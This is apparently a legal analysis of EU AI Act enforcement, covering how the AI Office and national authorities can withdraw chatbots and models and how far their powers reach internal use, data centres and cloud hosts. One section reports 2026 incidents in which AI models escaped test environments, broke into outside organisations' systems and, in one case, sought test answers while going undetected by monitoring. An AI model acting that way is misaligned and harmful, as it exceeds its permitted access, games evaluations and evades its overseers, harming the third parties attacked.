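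A full investigation could take months. The AI Office can probably order a withdrawal sooner by using Article 16(3) directly. Recital 33 of the Omnibus expressly allows the Office to rely on that provision, and Article 75c lists corrective actions under Article 16 separately from decisions that establish a breach. But the same recital bars the Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. A provider could object that the Office was ordering a withdrawal for a breach without first sending preliminary findings. That objection would be weaker if the Office based its order on an urgent risk.

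The AI Office also has the powers that Article 79 gives national authorities, including the power to provisionally ban products whose providers fail to act. The Act itself grants these powers, so they have a firmer legal basis than interim measures against models.

Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market. For an EU-wide order, it must notify an authority in each of the 27 member states. The Office must consult these authorities only "where appropriate", and they cannot veto its decision. Article 75 sets no waiting period between the notice and the decision.

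Refusing to comply can cost more than in a case about a model, because the AI Office can add daily payments. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is also higher, at 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is more. For most other breaches by large companies, the maximum is the same as for models.

The Office does not appear to have published any decision under these articles yet.

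### What a national authority can do about the model

A national authority cannot restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because only the Commission enforces the model rules. An authority that traces a product's fault to its model has to ask for help, and the form of the request depends on what it needs.

If a market surveillance authority lacks information about the model behind a high-risk system despite making "all appropriate efforts" to get it, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). The AI Office must then pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This should rarely be necessary, because Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Suppliers of open-source models have this duty too, although suppliers of other free and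 open-source components are exempt. The Omnibus made breaches of the duty punishable by a fine.

If the authority wants action against the model, it can ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers, which extend to requesting the model's withdrawal under Article 93. The authority must show that this is necessary and proportionate to help with its own tasks. Article 88(2) sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to give reasons for refusing.

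Under Article 75(2a), a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to assess a system that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it suspects the company of breaking. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it will not.

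A national authority that finds a dangerous chatbot built by a small firm on someone else's model can order it off the market within weeks. If the model's developer also makes the chatbot, the authority has to send its evidence to the AI Office in Brussels and wait. That wait could last four months, which is a long time if people are being hurt. The AI Office can reply the next day, but the authority cannot make it hurry.

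National authorities can also use powers under laws other than the AI Act. The Act leaves data protection law intact, for example, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority used that law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. In response, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about a month.

Customers can use some general-purpose AI systems directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a chatbot. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, Article 75(2) requires them to work with the AI Office to evaluate it. This helps most with chatbots built on another company's model, because the Office already supervises systems that developers build on their own models.

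### A developer's own chatbot

ChatGPT falls under the AI Office's supervision because OpenAI made both the chatbot and its models. Its designation as a very large online search engine, announced in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, has been a further reason since August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had four months to comply with the additional duties.

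Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million EU users. Other parts of the product may not count as part of a search engine. This hardly affects who enforces the AI Act for ChatGPT, because the AI Office supervises the whole product anyway. It would matter for a popular chatbot built on another company's model, because the Office might supervise the search function while national authorities supervised the rest.

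The Digital Services Act gives the Commission another way to deal with a lawful but harmful chatbot. The new duties include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, BNN Bloomberg reports. Recital 32 of the Omnibus treats these assessments as the starting point for AI inside very large services, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Officials may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

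Suppose a developer adds an image tool to its chatbot, and users can easily make it undress people in photographs. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that foreseeably produce such images of identifiable people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. The AI Office could confirm the problem from an ordinary user account, order the developer to keep its records, and issue its own preliminary findings. The developer might offer a better filter. If it refused, the proportionate order would probably be to disable the image tool. The Office could justify withdrawing the entire chatbot only if that failed.

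Even if the whole chatbot had to be taken off the market, the model would stay on sale. The developer could still sell access through its programming interface, and other firms' apps would work as before. It could also launch a new chatbot on the same model if the new product complied with the Act. The ban on these images applies to AI systems and, according to the preamble, should not stop developers from building the underlying technical capabilities. If another firm used the model for an undressing app, that firm would break the law, and a national authority would have to pursue it separately.

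If a developer offers a model in the EU only through its own chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot would in practice take the model off the market. The developer could still supply the model in another form, and to prevent that, the Commission would need to make a separate request under Article 93.

### A bank's credit-scoring tool

If a German bank builds a tool on an American company's model to decide who gets a loan, the AI Office does not supervise the tool, because the bank did not make the model. Even if the bank had made it, the exception for financial institutions would leave the tool with Germany's financial supervisor. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under Annex III, but the detailed duties for such uses begin only in December 2027.

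A bank that puts its tool into service before then is exempt from those duties until it significantly changes the tool's design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as such a change. Developers often retire old models, so the bank may not stay exempt for long.

Suppose the duties apply and, in early 2028, the supervisor finds that the tool rejects too many applicants from certain neighbourhoods because the bank tested it on poor data. If the bank also uses the tool in Austria and does nothing to correct it, the case could proceed as follows.

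| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The supervisor tells the bank what it intends to order |
| 15 February | The minimum ten working days for comments end |
| 16 February | The supervisor orders the bank to correct or withdraw the tool |
| 8 March | The maximum of 15 working days for the bank to act ends |
| 9 March | The supervisor bans the tool in Germany and notifies the Commission and other countries |
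| 9 June | The ban counts as justified if nobody has objected |
| 9 September | If somebody has objected, the Commission must have decided by now |

The German ban applies from 9 March, even if an objection follows. If the Commission then upholds the ban, every member state must take restrictive measures against the tool. If the Commission finds it unjustified, Germany must lift it. The AI Office does not need this exchange of notifications and objections for the systems it supervises, because it can act for the whole EU.

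The order would leave the American company's model on sale. The bank could keep using it for other work, such as drafting letters to customers. It could also repair the credit tool and bring it back with the same model.

The supervisor has a harder task if the bias comes from the model. It might try to order the American company to help, since the Act's definition of "operator" includes providers of general-purpose models. This argument is weak because Article 79 is about correcting AI systems, and the American company does not control the bank's tool. The supervisor would do better to ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2).

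The Commission might not be able to do much. The duties in Articles 53 and 54 concern documentation, copyright and representation, and do not require a model to be fair to loan applicants. To request mitigation, the Commission would need to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk. Discrimination in one bank would not be enough, but it might be if the same fault appeared in hundreds of banks. Until the Commission made such a finding, each supervisor would have to deal with the banks in its own country, and each bank would have to correct for a flaw that only the model's developer could remove at its source.

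## Do the powers cover a model that is still being trained, tested or used only inside the company?

The Commission's powers over a model mostly begin when its developer releases it in the EU. Before then, the AI Act excludes most training and testing, although the developer may already have to notify the Commission. The law is least clear when a company's own staff use a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo (2025), *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

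### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Under Mishcon de Reya's text of the article, this work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. For example, a developer might let an unreleased shopping assistant place real orders for a group of volunteers.

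Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion continues after the model goes into use, but few commercial models could qualify. It would cover a model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception, but not a commercial model just because a university uses it in a laboratory.

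The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the Commission's powers under Article 93 all depend on that definition. The definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, so a company that has released nothing in the EU could argue that it is not yet a provider.

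### Rules that apply before release

The best evidence that the Act does not exclude all unreleased models is the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52, which can fall due before training starts. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release. It also appears in an article, not just in the preamble. But the legislators may have wanted only an early warning, so the duty does not show that the Commission can stop a training run.

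The European Commission goes further in its guidelines, where it expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks continuously from the start of the large pre-training run, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Cybersecurity duties can also start early, which is sensible because someone could steal the weights before release.

The guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a developer sells a model in the EU and then tests a much more capable version built from the same run. On the Commission's view, the new version is part of a model already on the market, so Article 2(8) no longer excludes the tests from the Act. If the new version comes from a fresh pre-training run, the exclusion still applies.

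A developer might find that result hard to contest. If it relies on the same interpretation to keep the August 2027 deadline, it can hardly claim that the new version is a separate, unreleased model. The Court of Justice, however, might find it artificial to treat two versions with very different abilities as one model.

Companies that sign the code of practice accept more explicit limits. Pistillo explains that they commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continuing to develop or use it only if they find those risks acceptable. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and calls for signatories to report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Taken seriously, these commitments could require a company to pause a training run, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the scope of the Act.

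Pistillo separates a provider's duties before it releases a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, so once a provider releases a model, the Commission can reasonably ask what went wrong during testing and what the provider did about it. The Commission may therefore be able to investigate a test afterwards that it had no power to stop at the time.

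### Use by the company's own staff

Recital 97 contains the Act's most direct statements about internal use, and they are not easy to reconcile. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*,

- a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service;
- the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights;
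- models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties;
- models that developers use before release solely for research, development and prototyping fall outside the definition.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines the middle two statements by not applying the exception for internal processes to models with systemic risk. That is the natural reading of "always", which would otherwise add very little. But "always" can't mean that every powerful model is covered from its first day of training, because the recital's next sentence excludes models in development.

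The European Commission says in its FAQ that using a model for internal processes can count as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. If a developer's Paris office used an unreleased model to decide which customers to ban, the Commission could say that the model was already on the market.

Pistillo wrote the memorandum for the Cambridge Commentary and revised it in January 2026. Article 2(1) sets the scope of the Act, and the memorandum identifies four phrases in it that could cover internal use.

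| Wording in Article 2(1) | Internal use it might cover |
|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | A developer supplies a system for its own use in the EU |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | A developer gives its EU staff a system for business use |
| Deployers in the EU | An EU developer, or a foreign developer's EU staff, uses a system |
| Providers and deployers abroad whose system's output is used in the EU | A laboratory in California sends a system's research results to colleagues in Dublin |

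All four phrases concern AI systems, and the Act would impose few duties on an internal coding assistant as a system because it is usually not high-risk. To apply the model rules, Pistillo also needs the first statement from Recital 97. Companies seldom use a bare model for serious work. They give it an interface, tools, and permission to read files or run code, which makes it part of an AI system. Once a company puts that system into service, the recital treats the model inside it as placed on the market.

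This is the memorandum's strongest argument when the company uses the system in the EU. The Act's definition of "putting into service" expressly includes supply "for own use in the Union", so its plain wording covers a developer's own staff. The phrase about deployers also fits, since a deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority. But being a deployer does not in itself make a company subject to a model provider's duties.

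The argument that internal use counts as "placing on the market" is weaker. Pistillo supports it partly with the EU's deforestation law, which treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But Pistillo accepts that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Legislators who used both terms presumably meant different things by them.

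The phrase about output has the widest reach, because it could cover a system that runs entirely outside the EU, but it does little to bring models under the Act. If such a system writes a report that is sent to Dublin, the system has not obviously been put into service in the EU, so Recital 97 may not apply. A developer could also avoid the stronger argument by keeping unreleased models out of its European offices. The Act might then cover a model if one engineer used it in Paris, but not if thousands used it only in San Francisco.

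### Objections to covering internal use

A provider's most obvious objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for models. The provider could argue that legislators would have mentioned models in internal service if they had wanted to cover them. Pistillo replies that Recital 97 fills the gap, and that the Court of Justice has accepted recitals as a guide to interpretation.

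That reply is reasonable but open to challenge. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of Recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article, and a provider would use the same principle against Recital 97. The answer must be that Recital 97 explains what placing a model on the market means, without contradicting the article. This argument works better for a system that European staff use every day than for one they have only tried in a laboratory.

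Pistillo also argues that excluding internal models and the systems built on them would be perverse, because the Act would cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. That danger is real, but a provider could accept that the Act covers its internal system as a *system* and deny only that the model duties apply. This position would remove most of the inconsistency but leave the gap in safety rules.

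The exception for scientific research raises a different problem, because the Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to draw the line, because it also separates the two. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include improving a full-scale production process. By analogy, training a small model to study how neural networks work would be scientific, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

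The comparison offers useful examples, but its emphasis on scale does not fit the AI Act's research exception well. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. The words "specifically" and "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) better support a narrow exception, because a frontier model that a company also intends to sell does not have research as its only purpose.

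Article 2(8) fits more easily into Pistillo's account, which treats it as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external. The memorandum does not settle exactly which activities are excluded. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum, says more definitely that planning, pre-training and post-training all fall outside the Act.

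Article 3(63) is a bigger problem than Pistillo allows. It excludes models "used for" research before release, which could mean models that people are studying or models that people use to do research. The second meaning would exclude an unreleased model that a company uses to design its successor, one of the uses that most worry safety researchers. Recital 25 points against that meaning because it keeps most AI systems used for research within the Act, but the relevant sentence does not mention models. The better view is that the exclusion protects work on an unfinished model, not work done with a finished one. But the text does not clearly say so, and a company would rely on the ambiguity.

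Much of this argument does not arise under California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no such provision. Under its current text, the most likely results for a model with systemic risk are as follows.

| What the developer is doing | Do the model rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training a new model for the EU market | The duty to notify does; most others probably do not yet |
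| Testing a wholly new model in a laboratory | Probably not |
| Testing a new version of a model already sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's view |
| Letting EU staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work | Probably |
| Letting only staff outside the EU use it | Probably not |
| Using a model built only for scientific experiments | No |

### The summer 2026 incidents

Two sets of incidents during safety and capability evaluations were the first real test of these exclusions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. At the end of the month, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations.

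The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the companies later gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

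According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October covered the incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. A company could pursue recursive self-improvement for months without releasing anything, so the panel's agenda extended beyond products on sale. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

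The Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, but Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the decision could slip to January. The Commission had announced neither investigation by then.

Jurisdiction over such models is disputed. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the OpenAI case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, the situation described in Article 2(8). On this view, the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. Aviation handled the same problem better by letting independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

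The exception for real-world testing does not easily extend the powers to these models. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The models did affect real organisations, but neither company intended its model to attack outsiders, and a laboratory test does not become a real-world trial just because the laboratory's barriers failed.

People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument concerns the company's precautions rather than the test, and it is sensible because a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from development. Küsters says OpenAI's monitoring also failed to detect the behaviour, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. That would be useful evidence that the precautions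 were poor.

But poor precautions breach the Act only if it applied to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, but their duties for those models do not automatically extend to every internal experiment. The Commission would need a closer link, which it might find if the model under test came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale, or if the developer later released the tested model in the EU without properly addressing the test results.

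The Next Web reported that the OpenAI case involved two of the company's models, including its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already available in the EU when the tests took place, Article 2(8) would not cover the tests of Sol, even if the other model was unreleased. Küsters's argument is convincing for a wholly new model, but the Commission's is stronger for a model on sale or a new version of one. The companies' answers about where each model came from could therefore decide much of the dispute.

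Timing is another obstacle to a fine. The incidents took place before the Commission could fine model providers, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission had also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. It would have a stronger case for a fine if it proved a failure that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate containment of later tests. A request for new safeguards under Article 93 would not face the same objection, because it concerns future conduct and is not a punishment.

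### Withdrawing a model before its release

If a company has never supplied a model to anyone in the EU, there is nothing to withdraw in the ordinary sense. The product definitions discussed earlier are written for products that have already left their maker, and training a model does not supply it to anyone. However broadly a court read those definitions, the words "withdraw" and "recall" would be a poor basis for ordering a developer to stop a training run or delete the weights. Whether data protection law could be used to stop training is a separate question.

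"Withdrawal" and "recall" have more meaning if the company's European staff are using the model and a court accepts that this places it on the market. Withdrawal could then mean giving access to no additional EU staff, and recall could mean disabling the model for those who already have it. The company could comply by moving the work to California. That might protect people in the EU from mistakes in a local process, but it would not reduce the risk from a model that could escape over the internet from anywhere.

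Mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) would be more useful than withdrawal. If the Act covered the model and an evaluation justified a request, the Commission could ask the developer to strengthen containment, monitor the model more closely or pause dangerous tests. This would address the problem in the summer incidents and let the developer continue safer work. However, it would be difficult to show that the Act covers an unreleased model.

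The Commission might also try to prevent the release. An interim order can keep a model off the market, but it requires a prima facie breach, and a developer has few duties it can breach before release. The clearest is the duty to notify the Commission. The Commission could therefore find it easier to establish a breach when a developer has failed to report a training run than when a new model has escaped from the developer's control, although a late notice alone would rarely justify blocking a release.

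If the developer has complied with its early duties, the Commission may have to wait until the model reaches the EU market before it can act. Until then, it can ask for test results and discuss safeguards so that it is ready to act immediately on release. This gives a developer that wants European customers a good reason to fix problems early, but not a developer that plans to keep its best model for its own use.

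## Do the powers reach the data centres and cloud services where models are trained or served?

The AI Act gives the Commission no power to order a data centre to stop working. The Commission can make a developer open its servers to testers, and in some cases officials can enter a building in the EU and seal it for a short time. Any order to halt something must go to a company that has duties under the Act, and the company that owns the machines often has none.

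### Duties for companies, not buildings

Under Article 93, the European Commission "may request providers" to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The information requests and evaluations in Articles 91 and 92 also target providers, and Christoph describes all three as powers over model providers. A firm that rents chips to a developer receives none of these requests, even if the model is trained entirely in its data centre.

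The Act uses the number of computing operations only to classify models. A developer whose training run will pass 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but neither the developer nor the data centre needs a licence for the run. The Commission may not learn where the run takes place, because its guidelines (European Commission, 2025) do not list the location among the details that a notification should cover. It could ask for the location in a separate information request, but only from the provider.

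The model rules apply based on where the customers are. A model trained in Finland only for customers in the United States and Asia falls outside the rules, because nobody places it on the EU market. The EU could therefore host a very large training run that the model rules do not cover.

The Act comes closest to reaching data centres themselves through its cybersecurity requirement. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. If the AI Office learned that intruders were copying a frontier model's weights from a badly protected data centre near Dublin, that would look like a breach of Article 55. The Commission could then try to order the provider to take the model off those servers until they are secure, as an interim measure under Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation.

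For that one model, the order would have much the same effect as halting the facility, but it would bind only the provider, and other customers' work in the building would continue. The order would also rest on Article 5(3), whose legal basis is doubtful. A request for mitigation under limb (b) of Article 93 would be legally safer, but the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, which would take too long during a theft.

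### Access for testers

When the Commission evaluates a model, Article 2(2) of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation allows it to demand access beyond the public interface, including to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. For example, they might alter what the model has stored about a conversation and see how its answers change.

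This kind of access to the servers makes it much easier to check how many employees can copy the weights and whether the version under test is the one customers use. A tester who only sends prompts cannot determine either of these things.

"Hosting" normally means keeping a model ready to answer requests, so a cluster used only for training may fall outside the provision. The Commission could argue that a training run saves intermediate copies of the model, and that a server storing them hosts the model. That would fit its view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. If the model is entirely new and unreleased, the provider's stronger objection is that the Act does not yet allow an evaluation.

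The regulation does not say whether access can be physical. The preamble refers to programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools", which suggests remote access, and no article lets officials enter a building. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, but many developers rent servers that their engineers rarely see. The list of possible kinds of access is open-ended, so the Commission might argue for a visit. When the draft appeared, CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) highlighted the breadth of these access powers. But a right of entry is a serious intrusion, and a court would expect to find it in the Act itself.

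When a developer rents cloud servers, the Commission's decision binds the developer but not the cloud firm. The cloud contract may forbid outsiders from examining the lower layers of the system, which other customers share. The regulation requires the developer to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and a restrictive contract is probably such a constraint. The developer would have to renegotiate the contract or put a copy of the model on servers it can open to evaluators. If it did neither, the Commission could fine the developer but could not make the cloud firm cooperate.

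Access to a model for evaluation does not give the Commission a right to withdraw the model from customers. Access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A tester may therefore have to shut down or restart the copy under test, but withdrawing the model from customers would serve no testing purpose. The Commission would need an Article 93 request or an interim order to do that.

### Entering and sealing a building

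Officials have a right of entry in cases about AI systems. This right developed while the member states were negotiating the Digital Omnibus. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a draft from the Cypriot presidency of the Council gave the AI Office's inspectors powers comparable to those in competition law.

The final version is Article 75a(4), in the Future of Life Institute's text of the Omnibus. During an inspection, officials can

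- enter any business premises, land or property of the company in the EU;
- examine and copy data, whatever medium holds it;
- ask staff for explanations;
- seal premises, books and records.

The Office must tell the national authority before it arrives, but it does not have to warn the company. If the company resists, the national authority must help the Office, calling in the police if necessary, and the Office can impose daily penalty payments. Some countries require a court to authorise the inspection. The judge checks that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is needed.

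These powers apply only to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. When the legislators amended the Act, they gave the Commission no similar power over models. So the Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises in a case about ChatGPT, but not in a case about the models OpenAI sells to other firms.

The separation is looser in practice, because the Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act. If officials investigating a chatbot discovered that its developer had falsified a safety test of the underlying model, the Commission could probably use that evidence against the model's provider. It could not open a chatbot case as a pretext for gaining entry. The Office must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the company can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

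A data centre does not always count as the developer's premises. If the developer owns or leases the whole building, there is little doubt that it counts. In a shared building, the developer may rent a locked area, which officials could presumably enter. It is harder to say what counts as the developer's premises with an ordinary cloud service, because the customer rents capacity and may never learn which machines it is using.

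Article 75a covers the premises "of the operator concerned". The European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, from which the Office borrows its powers, covers any premises that a company "uses" for its business. The Office would prefer the second wording, which could include rented data centres. But the cloud firm would object to officials entering a site where its machines serve thousands of other customers. A judge might well find such a visit excessive, particularly since Article 75a also allows remote inspections.

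The power to copy data could be important because model weights are data. Read literally, Article 75a lets officials take away a copy of the weights if the weights are relevant to the case. Developers will dislike this, with some reason, because a second copy of a frontier model gives thieves a second target. The Office would have to protect its copy as well as the developer protects the original.

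Sealing a data centre under Article 75a would do little to interrupt the models running there. In competition cases, officials seal an office overnight so that nobody can remove or alter the files. Article 75a has the same aim, and allows seals only for the duration of the inspection and only as far as the inspection requires. Sealing a server hall does not stop the servers, which engineers usually control from somewhere else. It keeps technicians out, but that would hardly matter for a day or two.

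Officials could perhaps go further and seal individual machines, because the logs on them are records. If the company had to disconnect those machines, users might lose the chatbot for a while. But officials must remove the seals when the inspection ends. If the Office prolonged an inspection to keep a chatbot offline, the company could argue that the Office was misusing its powers, and would probably win.

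To halt the chatbot properly, the Office would use its corrective powers over AI systems, which include an order to make a system inoperable. These orders go to the company responsible for the product. If the company does nothing, Article 16(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires authorities to "ensure" that the product is withdrawn, recalled, restricted or banned, but does not specify how. Officials can remove physical goods from a shop, but to disable software on a remote server they need the cooperation of someone with access to it.

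### Orders to hosts and marketplaces

Article 14(4)(k) of the same regulation lets an authority impose requirements on companies that are not responsible for the product, but only if the product presents a serious risk that no other effective means can eliminate. The authority must first require that content about the product be removed from an "online interface", or that a warning be displayed there. If that fails, it can require "information society service providers" to restrict access to the interface, if necessary with the help of a third party such as a domain registry.

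An online interface is software, such as a website or an app, that a company uses to give people in the EU access to its products. The wording suits an online shop that sells dangerous toys. If an authority blocks the shop, sales stop but the toys already sold stay in people's homes. But people also use a chatbot through its website, so blocking the site takes the chatbot away from existing users too. This makes a power designed for online shops nearly as strong as a recall.

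A cloud host very probably counts as an information society service provider. The EU regulation takes its definition from an older directive, which covers services normally supplied for payment, electronically, at a distance and at the customer's request. Cloud hosting, app stores and model marketplaces all fit that description.

The host only has to restrict access to the *interface*, so it might disconnect a website or block European visitors. It would not have to delete the model, switch off the chips or stop the developer's other work. Many chatbots also have their website on one company's servers and their model on another's. Only the first company gives users access to the interface, so the authority might have no power over the company whose chips run the model.

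Business customers count as end users, so the power could also cover a programming interface that gives them access to an AI system. The power does not cover access to a model on its own, because the AI Act extends the Market Surveillance Regulation only to AI systems, not to models. It is also no use against a training run, because there is no interface to block and there are no users to protect.

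An authority also can't order a cloud firm to search all its servers for copies of a banned chatbot, though an order can name a particular website. The regulation leaves in place the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for material they don't know about and from any general duty to monitor their customers.

Article 7(2) adds a softer duty for online service providers to help an authority, if asked in a specific case, reduce the risks from a product "offered for sale online through their services". This clearly covers a marketplace that sells finished AI products, but probably not a host that only rents out servers, because the only thing on sale through its service is computing.

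The AI Office can use Article 14(4)(k) for the systems it supervises, but it may be unable to penalise a host that does not comply. The fines and daily payments in Article 75c apply to "operators", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only rents out servers is none of these. The Office could ask a national authority for help, and the authority would have to give it, but any penalty would then depend on national law.

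Even so, large cloud firms have little reason to risk their European business for one customer, so most would probably obey a formal order. National authorities hold the same power over the systems they supervise, and each country decides whether they can use it directly, through another public body or only with a court's approval. A block could therefore take hours in one country and weeks in another.

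### When a cloud firm answers for the model

A cloud firm does not become a model's provider by storing or reselling it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer remains the provider if it uploads its model to a repository that another company runs.

A cloud firm that modifies a model can become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Cloud firms often don't know the original figure. For those that can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A cloud firm with 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 78 days to reach it. Compressing a model to run on cheaper chips takes far less compute, so ordinary hosting work will almost never make a cloud firm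 a provider.

It can be unclear who modified a model. If a bank fine-tunes a model through a cloud firm's interface, the bank chooses the data, but the weights stay on the cloud firm's servers. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the cloud firm as the modifier.

The Commission also treats a cloud firm as a model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU but the firm builds the model into its own chatbot for Europeans. The guidelines do not cover a firm that sells the model without building it into a product. It would be strange for that firm to escape the duties by doing less work, but the Act defines a provider as someone who developed the model or had it developed, and the cloud firm did neither.

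Importers and distributors have their own duties, but the Act defines both only for AI systems, so a marketplace that sells access to a model alone is neither. A marketplace that sells another firm's finished customer-service agent is probably a distributor, and an authority can order it directly to stop selling the agent. It may instead be an importer if it is based in the EU and is the first to offer a non-EU company's product there.

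### Customers outside the EU

A restriction on supply in the EU would normally apply to customers in the EU, wherever the servers are, so the provider would have to sort its customers by location. It could still use servers in Sweden to answer requests from Brazil, but it would have to stop answering requests from Spain, even from servers in Virginia.

Limb (b) of Article 93 might go further, because it refers to mitigating a risk and does not mention the market. If criminals in another country used a model running in Ireland to break into European hospitals, blocking European customers would not protect the hospitals. The Commission could argue that the provider has to fix or suspend the dangerous capability for everyone.

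The provider would answer that the Act regulates the EU market, not exports. The Commission's argument is fairly strong while the model is also on sale in the EU, because the provider must keep reducing systemic risks at EU level, and that duty does not exclude risks that arrive from abroad. The argument is weaker once the provider has left the EU market altogether, because the Commission would have trouble showing that the Act still applies to the model, even if the servers in Ireland were still running it.

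Similarly, if every copy of a chatbot runs in Frankfurt, an order to make it inoperable by switching it off there would cut off users worldwide. The wording doesn't rule this out, but the company could usually argue that blocking European users would be a milder measure that protects them just as well.

### Five cases

In the first four cases below, the developer sells both a model with systemic risk and its own chatbot in the EU. "Chatbot case" means a case under the rules for AI systems.

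| Where the model runs | Access for testers | Entry and sealing | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented data centre in the US | The developer must arrange it | None | The Commission can ask the developer to stop serving the EU |
| Rented data centre in the EU | The developer must arrange it | In a chatbot case, if the site counts as the developer's premises | The same, and service to other countries can normally continue |
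| A cloud firm's own EU data centre, running its own model | The cloud firm must give it | In a chatbot case | The Commission can ask the cloud firm to stop serving the EU |
| A marketplace's servers, with another firm's model | The developer must arrange it with the marketplace | None in a case about the model | The Commission can ask the developer to have the model delisted |
| A user's own machine, with public weights | The Commission can download the weights itself | A national authority may inspect a business that uses an AI system | A national authority can act against the AI system, but the Commission can't send the user an Article 93 request |

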